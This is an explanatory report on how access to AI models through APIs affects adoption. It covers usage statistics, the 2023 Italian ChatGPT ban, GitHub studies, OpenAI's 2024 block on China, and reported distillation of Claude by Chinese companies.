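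Token volume must therefore have grown by more than a quarter, whereas the 2025 coefficient would have predicted about 7 per cent. The October figures do not give a clean estimate either, because some of the actual growth would have happened at any price. The average also falls when customers move to cheaper models.

Information seems to be a more serious constraint for complicated work. Customers pay for every token they send, so they have a reason to include only what the model needs. Appel and colleagues relied on this incentive to estimate how much background different tasks require. They used answer length as a rough measure of complexity, since short answers went with jobs such as replying to questions about a shop's goods and long ones with jobs such as designing experiments.

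Across tasks, a 1 per cent longer input went with a 0.38 per cent longer output. At that rate, outputs are only about 30 per cent longer when inputs are twice as long, and they double in length only when inputs are roughly six times as long. Part of the reason may be technical, since some models make worse use of very long inputs.

Appel and colleagues compare reorganising part of a large program with planning how to sell to an important customer. For the first job, Claude may need to read all the code, which most software companies keep in one place. For the second, it would need the sales database and also what account managers, marketers and outside contacts know but have never written down. A firm can get access to a capable model through an API in a day, but it still has to collect this information, which may require new data systems and changes to who records what.

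### The 2026 reports

By November 2025, computing tasks had risen slightly to 46 per cent of API traffic, and a single task, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for one record in ten. The combined share of the ten most common tasks rose from 28 to 32 per cent. Office and administrative work rose three percentage points to 13 per cent, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that businesses were automating email, document processing, scheduling and customer records.

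The March report covers one week in February 2026. Coding's share of API traffic had risen again because Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, had become a large part of the sample. This complicates comparison with earlier reports, since less of the sample showed what other companies had built. The classifier may also assign each of the many small requests behind one instruction to a different task. Anthropic reports that this kept the share of the top ten tasks almost flat, at 33 per cent, despite the increase in coding.

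The size of the increase is also uncertain, more so than its direction. Anthropic reports that computing's share has grown by 14 per cent in the API since August and fallen by 18 per cent in chat. But the chat shares it published for those months were 36 and 35 per cent, a fall of about 3 per cent.

Automation still dominated API traffic in November but fell sharply in February. Augmentation rose only slightly, so more records must have fitted neither label. Claude Code may again explain this, because a small step in the middle of a long job is hard to classify without seeing the rest. The fall is therefore poor evidence that companies had cut back on automation.

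Two kinds of work outside software, automated trading and sales outreach, at least doubled their share of API traffic between November and February. Trading programs used Claude to monitor markets and propose investments. For sales outreach, companies had Claude research whether a business was a likely buyer, fill gaps in customer records, produce sales material and draft the first email.

API customers also seem to weigh cost against value when they choose a model. For every extra $10 an hour that people earn for a type of task, the share of requests going to Opus, then Anthropic's most capable and expensive class of model, rose by 2.8 percentage points in the API and 1.5 points in chat. Firms that choose this way are sensitive to price, even if price has little influence on which tasks they automate.

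In June 2026 Anthropic began sampling usage continuously instead of one week at a time, added a classifier for what each conversation produced, and separated the API from chat and from Cowork, its agent for office work. The main results on outputs cover only chat and Cowork, so they do not add to the earlier API data.

Anthropic found that the typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt. Claude Code users more often choose the strongest models, but this difference persisted when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model. How people access a model thus appears to affect how much work they hand over to it, although people who want to delegate may also choose the product that makes it easy.

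### Counting the firms that use AI

Anthropic's records cover only firms that are already customers, whereas the US Census Bureau surveys businesses about whether they use AI at all. In August 2025, 9.7 per cent said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, up from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023. The share was one in four in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and about one in 40 in accommodation and food services.

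In *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Fortune reported from Census figures that roughly a quarter of American businesses were using AI by December 2026, as were more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. The Census Bureau had by then widened its question to cover any business function, so some of the increase since 2025 comes from the new wording.

Other measures give much higher figures. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, attributes the differences to who was measured and what counted as adoption. Ramp counts any business that paid for an AI product in a given month. The consulting firm McKinsey asks individuals whether their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function, and over a third of its respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

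| Measure | Coverage | What counts as adoption | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey | National sample of US businesses | The business reports recent use | About 25% (reported December 2026) |
| Ramp AI Index | More than 85,000 US businesses that use Ramp | The business paid for AI that month | 56.8% (October 2026) |
| McKinsey survey | 1,719 people in 97 countries | The respondent reports regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% (May to June 2026) |

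These distinctions are easy to overlook. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September. This matches Ramp's figure for its own customers but is about twice the Census estimate for the country. None of the three measures separates API use from chat subscriptions.

Ramp's data is more useful for measuring how deeply firms use AI. In October 2026 the median firm spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the median among the top 1 per cent spent $10,200, or 625 times as much. That top 1 per cent supplied 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue from Ramp's customers. Most of these firms were venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and Kharazian finds that spending is not expanding beyond those sectors.

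Within firms, spending was also concentrated in engineering teams, which accounted for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. This is consistent with the large share of coding in Anthropic's records. Customer support had the most striking growth, with its share rising from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October. Kharazian thinks companies may be using models to run customer-service chatbots.

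### What happened inside companies

Usage records don't cover what customers do with an answer after they receive it, so Anthropic also asked them. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI.

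*AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) lists manufacturers, law firms, hedge funds, publishers and trucking firms among the companies interviewed. Contractors, especially those abroad, were the first to lose work. Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so the interviews can show how adoption happens but not how often. All were paying customers, so the sample leaves out firms that tried Claude and gave up.

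Anthropic's own offices provide a more detailed example of AI use outside software. As staff adopted AI agents, each salesperson closed more sales and the company processed more contracts. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools.

The agents then produced more than people could read. By August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Some employees began to spend time on "meta-work", the study's term for building tools to see what the agents are doing and monitoring their progress. Hiring managers began to value judgment and autonomy more and technical expertise less.

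Anthropic is an extreme case, because it makes Claude and has arranged its work around it. But a firm that used Claude for the sales outreach described above would face the same difficulty. Claude can research thousands of possible buyers, but someone still has to decide which are worth a meeting and whether the emails are fit to send.

### Is access or organisation the bottleneck?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI adoption will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that invention can be fast, but that the speed of the spread depends on how quickly people, organisations and institutions change.

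Narayanan and Kapoor compare the adoption of AI to that of electricity. Factory owners gained little when they swapped a steam engine for an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned the factory around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and firms will want proof that a system is reliable.

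Customer support grew from a negligible share of Ramp's classified spending to more than an eighth of it in four months, and sales and trading workflows doubled their share of Anthropic's traffic in three. Changes that fast would be hard to imagine if each firm had to train its own model instead of using an API. They also occurred in work where much of the necessary information is already in help-desk records, customer databases or market data. Where the task suits the model and the information is available, API access seems to be enough for adoption to grow quickly.

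Nearly equal access to Claude across American states has not so far produced equal use. Anyone in the United States can open an account on the same terms, but use per person varies from state to state. Anthropic found that in November 2025 the share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in chat use between states. States with low use were catching up, but in its March 2026 report Anthropic raised its estimate of how long that would take from 2–5 years to 5–9 years.

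Evidence from software companies is especially informative because their code is already digital and their staff know how to use an API. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet.

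Coding became more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, where a colleague checks a change before the firm accepts it. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Checking is likely to be even harder in fields where results cannot be tested automatically.

Appel and colleagues explain the long tail of rarely used tasks in a similar way. They use economists' "O-ring" theory, in which one weak component can ruin the whole product. The theory is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A task may need a capable model, the firm's internal data and a regulator's approval, and the lack of any one can prevent adoption. If a project needs five things and has an independent 80 per cent chance of getting each, it has a 33 per cent chance of getting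 all five.

The earlier break-even condition, n × (v − p) > I, helps to reconcile these findings. For reading invoices, I, the one-off cost of connecting to a model and testing it, was $20,000. Suppose instead that a firm wants Claude to plan its sales to important customers. Gathering the scattered information costs $2 million, and each plan is worth $100 more than its tokens cost, so the firm needs 20,000 plans to break even. If it has 500 such customers and wants a new plan for each of them every quarter, that will take ten years. If the tokens for each plan cost a dollar, making them free would shorten that by about five weeks.

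These figures are invented, but they show how both sides can be right about different kinds of work. Simple uses need little beyond the model, so access and falling prices decide how soon firms adopt them. For complicated uses, the firm's own preparation is the larger cost, and the provider can do little to reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits complicated uses much better than simple ones. Spending is concentrated in a few sectors, which suggests that much of the economy's work still requires this preparation, although some firms may see little value in AI.

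Usage records cannot show how much API access itself contributed, because they cover only customers who had it. A firm that sends Claude 200,000 invoices might otherwise have used OpenAI's API, run an open-weight model, paid clerks to type in the amounts, or left the work undone. Access to Anthropic's API makes almost no difference in the first case and a large difference in the last, but the records would look identical. Growth in usage does not isolate the effect of access either, because models improved, prices fell and firms gained experience over the same period.

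Chen and Stratton come closer by comparing firms that adopted at different times, but those firms chose when to adopt and may have done so just when they were ready to benefit. A cleaner test needs an outside event that cuts off some people's access but not that of similar people, as when ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy for a month in 2023.

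## Italy, 2023: what a month without ChatGPT did to programmers' work

Unlike firms that choose when to adopt AI, Italian programmers had no say in when their country's ban on ChatGPT began. They all lost access at once, regardless of skill, for a reason unrelated to their work, while programmers in neighbouring countries kept it. If output then changed more in Italy than elsewhere, the loss of ChatGPT is the most likely cause.

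But *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026), a study of a coding assistant, objects that experiments that take away an established tool measure the harm from losing it rather than the benefit of having it. A programmer who has arranged the working day around ChatGPT may do worse in the first weeks without it than one who never used it.

### The order and its end

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT had a data breach involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to the Italian news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order, cited in Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The order temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no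 legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models.

The authority announced the order on 31 March, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

On 12 April the authority published its conditions for lifting the order (Garante privacy, *ChatGPT*) and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet them. OpenAI had to explain how it processed personal data, let people object to its use in training, and ask users in Italy to declare that they were adults. ChatGPT returned on 28 April (ANSA, *ChatGPT available in Italy again*, 2023), while the authority's investigation continued.

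### Difference-in-differences

Two research teams studied the ban with a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a group that the event did not touch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Italian programmers made an average of 20 code changes a week before the ban and 17 during it, while French programmers went from 18 to 17. The estimated effect of the ban is

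(17 − 20) − (17 − 18) = −2.

Italian programmers' output fell from 20 changes a week to 17 during the ban. French output fell by one without a ban, perhaps because of Easter. Italian output would presumably have fallen by one too, to 19, so losing ChatGPT reduced it by two changes a week, or about 11 per cent. It would be wrong to compare only Italy before and during the ban, which would put the loss at three, or only the two countries during the ban, which would suggest no loss.

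The method assumes that output in both countries would have moved in parallel if Italy had kept access to ChatGPT. Researchers cannot observe what Italians would have done with ChatGPT in April 2023, but they can check whether output in the two countries moved together in the preceding weeks. They can also follow the same people over time, so that lasting differences in skill do not distort the comparison. They cannot rule out that another event affected only Italy in the same weeks.

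### Two studies, two answers

Both studies use data from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub keeps a dated public record of what users do in open projects. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covers the days immediately around the ban. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger group over 16 weeks.

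| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared with Italy | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Main measure of output | Whether a programmer did any productive work on GitHub that day | Code changes, proposed changes and new projects per week |
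| "Less experienced" | Accounts opened in 2017 or later, about half the sample | Newest quarter of accounts |
| Effect on all programmers | No significant change in output | Down 6.4% |
| Effect on the less experienced | Up about 8%, with more proposed changes accepted | Down 15.2% |
| Effect on the more experienced | Fewer reported problems closed | No significant change in output |

On an average day, 23 per cent of the less experienced programmers in Kreitmeir and Raschky's sample did some productive work on GitHub. The ban raised that share by 1.9 percentage points, an estimate barely distinguishable from chance. The evidence is stronger for their measure of quality, the share of a programmer's proposed changes that project owners accepted. It rose by 1.2 percentage points from a base of 2.6 per cent, which is low because most programmers propose nothing on most days.

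Experienced programmers' daily chance of completing one routine task, closing an "issue" (a reported bug or request), fell by 0.8 percentage points from 2.0 per cent, though this result is also statistically weak. As a check, Kreitmeir and Raschky reran the analysis as if the ban had begun a week earlier, and then did the same for the week before Easter 2022. Neither test produced the same pattern.

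Beginners may have done better without ChatGPT because it gave wrong answers confidently and they knew too little to notice. Kreitmeir and Raschky favour this explanation, citing an analysis of 517 programming questions in which 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers were incorrect and users overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. They also accept that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction.

Bonabi and colleagues found almost the opposite. The newest users' output fell by 15.2 per cent and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. Output also fell by 15.2 per cent among users with moderate experience. Programmers took up 8.4 per cent fewer languages that were new to them, although this estimate is less certain.

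One of their results is hard to attribute to ChatGPT access. Knowledge sharing, their term for reviewing other people's code, reporting problems and joining discussions, did not change significantly during the ban. After the ban ended, it rose to 9.6 per cent above its earlier level. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had freed up time for it, but the same people also had ChatGPT before the ban.

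The two teams agree that experienced programmers' total output barely changed and that the effect depended on experience. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of natural experiments in programming, which point to modest average gains and large differences between levels of experience. The two teams disagree about both the direction and the size of the effect on beginners.

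Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short period that Kreitmeir and Raschky examined, four days, since programmers design, write, test and revise software over weeks. Their own weekly estimates count against this explanation. If the short period were the main reason for the disagreement, they should have found little effect in the first week of the ban and a larger fall later. Instead, they found output 7.9 per cent lower in the first week, which includes those four days, and no significant fall in the second or third.

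A difference in what the teams measured may explain more. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure counts a programmer who makes one change in a day the same as one who makes 20, so beginners who worked on more days but got less done would look better in their study and worse in Bonabi's. But Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they counted actions instead. The teams also defined beginners differently, and Bonabi's team matched Italian users with similar people abroad before comparing them.

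The findings may also be fragile. Kreitmeir and Raschky reported a "sizable but short-lived decline in output" after the same ban in an earlier version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). The longer study deserves more weight on the overall effect because it covers more people and has eight weeks of data from before the ban to check whether the countries were following similar trends. The evidence from Italy on beginners is unsettled.

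### How much the ban can tell us about access

GitHub Copilot, an assistant built by GitHub and OpenAI that suggests code as a programmer types, stayed available in Italy during the ban. To see whether programmers had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages that it did not. Output fell by 5.2 per cent in the first group and 8.5 per cent in the second. The researchers consider these declines similar and conclude that few people switched. Switching could explain the smaller decline in the first group, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

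The teams also disagree about whether rival chatbots were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, whereas Bonabi and colleagues date both chatbots' European launches to after the ban. People could also get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, and Italian searches for VPNs jumped. Anyone who kept using ChatGPT this way is still counted as having lost it, so the measured effect is smaller than the effect of a complete loss.

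Neither study covers private projects, so both miss much of the code that companies write. The models of 2023 were also much weaker than today's. Losing a chatbot for a month was an inconvenience when a programmer mainly asked it questions and copied out the answers. A firm that now gives whole tasks to coding agents would probably lose more in a month without them, and its beginners would face different errors from those ChatGPT made in 2023.

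Four weeks is too short for most firms to develop a new product or reorganise around the loss of an old one. The 6.4 per cent figure is also a poor guide to what happens when a provider closes an API. Programmers could still write code without ChatGPT, but Copy.ai relied on a model to produce its slogans, so if it had lost API access it would have had to find another supplier or stop selling.

### Opening access to some languages first

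GitHub Copilot's launch allows the reverse comparison, between people who gained a tool and those who did not. When Copilot became available in October 2021, it supported the programming languages Python and Rust but not R or Haskell. Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer used this difference in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation* (2024) to study packages, the free add-ons that volunteers write for each language.

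The study paired 1,187 Python packages with R packages that had been similarly active before the launch, and 1,373 Rust packages with Haskell ones. Python packages gained 6.8 more code changes a quarter than the comparison with R predicted, a rise of 37 per cent. Two other versions of the analysis gave 27 and 30 per cent. The rise for Rust was 54 per cent. The study ends at the release of ChatGPT because R and Haskell programmers had a capable model too from then on.

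To find out what sort of work had grown, Yeverechyahu and colleagues checked whether each change added a new function, and had a language model classify the programmers' descriptions of their changes. New features and maintenance, such as fixing bugs and tidying code, both increased, but maintenance increased more. They suggest that improving existing code is easier for a model than working out what a project should do next, because the existing code supplies most of the information needed.

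This study comes closest to isolating the effect of access. OpenAI's Codex, the model behind Copilot, could already handle R and Haskell, and leaving them out was a business decision. The same model was therefore easily available to one group but not the other. The study also captures an effect of AI progress, because an upgrade to the model in June 2022 raised contributions further and widened the gap between maintenance and new features.

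The estimate would be too high if Copilot drew volunteers from R to Python, because R's loss would be counted as part of Python's gain. It is also much larger than the loss in Italy, but the two are hardly comparable, since the Copilot estimate covers popular packages over more than a year with a specialised tool, while the Italian estimate covers all active users over four weeks with a general one. More changes also do not necessarily mean proportionally better software.

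### New firms after ChatGPT

Starting a company takes longer than fixing a bug, so AI's effect on new firms appears only in data covering several years. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) compared American industries by how much of their work people were already doing with AI. They measured this exposure with the Anthropic Economic Index, the usage records described above. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of new firms rose by 20 per cent more in industries with above-median exposure than in the rest. They got similar results with data from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot.

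The increase was concentrated in places with little venture capital and few workers specialised in the industry. The new firms were also smaller. In a separate sample of startups, those in more exposed fields had nearly 25 per cent fewer employees than the others at the end of their first year. Their founders more often described themselves as having technical skills and less often mentioned management or raising money.

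Separating access from progress is much harder here than in the Copilot study, because ChatGPT's release gave the public a better model and an easy way to use it at once, and all American founders got both. The comparison therefore shows that more firms appeared where AI was useful, but not how many would have appeared if the same models had existed and fewer people could use them. The effect also grew over time, as models improved and prices fell. Recovery from the pandemic is another possible explanation, but the result held when Bena and colleagues left out 2020 and accounted for how badly each industry had suffered.

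Wider access to generative AI seems to have helped people who lacked a particular skill to launch products. In *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Cao and Bhatia (2025) studied first launches on Product Hunt, a website where founders present new digital products. After Copilot's general release in June 2022, launches rose by 42 per cent more in categories that made heavy use of generative AI than in other categories. The effect was twice as large for founders without managerial experience or training as for those with it, but it did not differ significantly with technical expertise.

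On average, generative AI had almost no effect on whether a venture obtained venture capital, but it improved the chances of founders with technical backgrounds. Founders without business training could thus get a product to market more easily, while investors' money went to people who could do more with the technology. The starting date marks a change in access, since Copilot had previously been in a limited preview. But Cao and Bhatia also attribute the results to the many tools that followed, some of them running on much better models, so the 42 per cent reflects both wider access and better tools.

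Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021 and estimated each one's exposure, meaning how much of its work generative AI could do. After ChatGPT's release, employment fell by about 7.5 per cent at a fully exposed startup, compared with one that had no exposure, and by about 3 per cent at a startup with median exposure. Departures rose while hiring hardly changed, and most of the jobs lost were junior ones.

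The cuts were much deeper where the founder could program. At full exposure, employment fell by about 19 per cent under founders with computer science degrees, against 3 to 5 per cent under founders without technical backgrounds. ChatGPT was equally available to both groups, so access alone cannot explain the difference. The difference fits the earlier evidence that a firm's gains from a model depend on its ability to reorganise work around it. The initial fall came within two quarters of the release, too soon for later models to have caused it, but they probably helped it persist into 2025.

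Gupta and colleagues also found new startups in exposed markets, but the increase was only 6 per cent, and the jobs these created roughly offset the losses at existing startups. Bena and colleagues, by contrast, found that employment at firms up to a year old rose by about 7 per cent in exposed industries. The estimates of new firms differ partly because Gupta and colleagues counted companies of the kind that seek venture capital, while the 20 per cent figure covers new firms of every kind in a commercial directory. Bena and colleagues found a rise of just 3.8 per cent in official data on business applications, which use broader industry categories. All these measures show more firms starting in exposed industries, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

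The most direct evidence on APIs comes from the new companies' products. Bena and colleagues used AI tools to search startups' websites and other public sources for signs of how the startups used AI. Among those whose products depended on generative AI, only 1.3 per cent were building core models or the infrastructure beneath them. About 44 per cent relied heavily on other companies' models or APIs, and another 51 per cent combined such services with substantial work of their own. These shares are rough because many startups published too little to classify, but nearly all the products needed another company's model. Bena and colleagues urge governments that want more such firms to ensure reliable access.

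## China, 2024 to 2026: what happened when American providers closed their APIs

Developers in China never had reliable access to American models. OpenAI did not officially sell its services there, but many programmers reached its API through intermediaries. On 24 June 2024, OpenAI emailed users that it would block API traffic from unsupported regions starting 9 July. Shi (2024), in *US’ OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China*, reported that the block covered mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, none of which was on OpenAI's list of 188 supported countries and regions.

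Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) reported that OpenAI was enforcing an existing policy and that its reason for acting then was unclear. A month earlier, OpenAI said it had cut off at least five covert influence operations. The US government was also pressing for tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced AI.

### Competing for OpenAI's developers

The block threatened start-ups that, like Copy.ai, could not run their products without someone else's model. An industry insider quoted in Chen's South China Morning Post article *Tech war* said a number of Chinese start-ups were building apps on OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI earned revenue from them.

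Chinese providers began recruiting these developers within a day. *US firm's AI tech ban set to inspire homegrown innovation* (Fan and Cheng, 2024), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, described their offers. Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, promised 150 million free tokens, training and consulting. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, offered 50 million tokens and free help adapting its Ernie model to a customer's needs. Alibaba's cloud business offered 22 million tokens and help with migration, and the start-up 01.AI offered its models at half price.

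The million-invoice job described earlier takes 2.1 billion tokens, so Zhipu's gift would have covered about 71,000 invoices, plenty for testing a new supplier but far too little to run a business on. The offers mainly reduced the one-off cost of connecting and testing (I in the earlier break-even condition), which normally discourages developers from switching. The offers are evidence of how much Chinese providers wanted the customers, but they don't measure how many moved.

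The block also caused trouble for developers who were trying to comply. The Decoder described one who received a warning about traffic from unsupported regions. About 5 per cent of the developer's traffic seemed to have triggered the warning, but OpenAI apparently could not say which of several projects it came from.

### Azure and the ownership rule

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud platform, did not join OpenAI's block on China. In July 2024 a spokesperson said that nothing had changed in its offering there, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won't Follow OpenAI in Blocking China's Access to AI Models*. Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China* reported that Azure became the only compliant way to use OpenAI's models from the mainland. On 21 October Microsoft ended access for individuals, citing local regulatory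 requirements, but business customers could still legally use the models, including GPT-4.

A regional block depends on where a request comes from, which may not show who controls the customer. Anthropic addressed this in September 2025 by extending its ban to companies more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. A software firm in Singapore would lose access to Claude if a Chinese company bought it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic gave national security as its reason for refusing to sell to customers in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

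The text of a request does not show who owns the company that sent it, so this rule works only if the provider can identify its customers. In February 2026 Anthropic announced stricter checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups. By September it could also require proof of identity when it saw signs that someone was reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it banned accounts that did not provide that proof.

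### ChatGPT's traces in scientific papers

In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) tested whether regional restrictions reduce ChatGPT use by looking for signs of it in scientific preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has reviewed them. Their data ends in March 2024, before OpenAI's API block, but OpenAI already required an internet address and phone number from a supported country to open an account.

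Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". Bao and colleagues took abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, had it polish copies of them, and trained software to tell the two versions apart. They applied the software to about 234,000 preprints in biology and medicine, and to a sample of 106,000 from computing, physics, mathematics and other fields. They compared papers that had no author in a supported country with the rest, adjusting for subject and month.

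By August 2023, the software flagged about 22 per cent of preprints from China and 11 per cent of those from countries with legal access. The table gives the adjusted difference in percentage points. A positive number means more use in countries without legal access.

| Preprints compared | First ten weeks after ChatGPT's release | Whole period to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 | +7.9 |
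| Computing, physics, mathematics and other fields | −2.1 (not significant) | +2.2 |
| Asian countries where English is not an official language | −0.7 (not significant) | +2.2 |

Bao and colleagues made the comparison within Asia because scientists who do not work in English have more reason to want help writing English. Chinese chatbots do not explain the early gap, because it appeared before Baidu's Ernie Bot opened to the general public at the end of August 2023.

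The study is good evidence that the restrictions did not keep ChatGPT out of Chinese science, but much weaker evidence that they had no effect. Nobody knows how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT if OpenAI had let them, and South Korean and Japanese researchers are an imperfect guide. The first ten weeks give the cleanest measurement because ChatGPT had no major public rival then, but few papers from those weeks could have used it. In computing, physics and mathematics, the margin of error runs from 4.6 points less use in restricted countries to 0.5 points more. A shortfall of 4.6 points would have been very large, because so few researchers anywhere were using ChatGPT at the time.

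Polishing an abstract also takes only a few messages. A company that serves customers through an API needs a connection that works all day for years, so it may be much less willing than a scientist to use an unofficial route.

### American restrictions and open models

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a broader reaction to American policy. They studied "forks" on GitHub, which are copies programmers make of other people's projects to use or change. A rise in forks of language-model projects would suggest that more people were turning to technology they could run themselves.

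The study covers four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidises American chipmaking, and three rounds of controls on chip exports in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For each event, it compares the number of forks with the number in the week before. Forks attributed to China rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week, or about one extra copy a week for every seven projects, compared with 0.012 for forks attributed to the United States.

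Jin and colleagues used a crude method to locate programmers. They counted every fork made before 18:00 as Chinese and every later one as American. GitHub's records use Coordinated Universal Time, so the 18 hours counted as Chinese include the European working day and the American morning. The October 2022 baseline is also a problem because it largely coincided with China's National Day holiday, and activity would probably have risen anyway when people returned to work. They also compared these projects with ones unrelated to language models, which should remove some of that effect, but the figure of 0.131 does not include this adjustment.

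None of the four events closed an API, so the study's findings apply to API closures only by analogy. Losing an API removes a supplier, but losing access to chips makes it harder to train and run any large model, including an open one. The findings are consistent with restrictions pushing Chinese developers towards open models, but they do not establish that this happened, and Jin and colleagues describe the relationship as an association. They also find that Chinese releases of open models were increasing rapidly after 2022, so OpenAI's block in July 2024 cannot have started the trend.

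### How distillation works

Chinese laboratories that build their own models also wanted access to American ones, to train on the answers. This technique, called distillation, is routine when a company applies it to its own models. Anthropic and other leading developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

The developer begins with a student model that can already produce text and a large set of prompts covering the skills it should learn, such as repairing programs. The developer sends each prompt to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answer. It then discards bad answers, for example by running the code and keeping only programs that work. The remaining worked examples would have taken experts a long time to write.

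The developer next trains the student to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, training reduces the quantity

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually produced, based on the prompt and the answer so far. If the student gives that token a probability of 50 per cent, it adds 0.69 to the total. At 90 per cent it adds only 0.11. Repeating this over millions of answers makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written, including on prompts neither has seen.

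A teacher model can also score several of a student model's answers against a list of criteria, and the developer then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The teacher's own answers are especially valuable when they include its reasoning, because the student can learn the intermediate steps as well as the result.

Distillation is cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. A million 500-token prompts, each with a 1,000-token answer, would cost $5,500 at the October 2026 price of Claude Haiku 4.5. More capable teachers cost several times as much, and the developer still needs chips and a good student model, but the bill is tiny compared with the $100 million that training GPT-4 may have cost. API customers normally pay a small share of the cost of developing a model, and a distiller takes advantage of that to build a competitor.

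### The accounts and exchanges Anthropic counted

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in February 2026. Just Security reported that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' output. Anthropic gave the most detailed figures. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, including over 13 million to MiniMax. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

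In June, Anthropic sent a letter accusing Alibaba of what it called the largest known attack of this kind on Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reported that the alleged attack involved 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

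Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, extended the accusations to seven Chinese companies.

| Company and its models | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | None | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
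| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | No period given |
| SenseTime | None | No count given | No period given |

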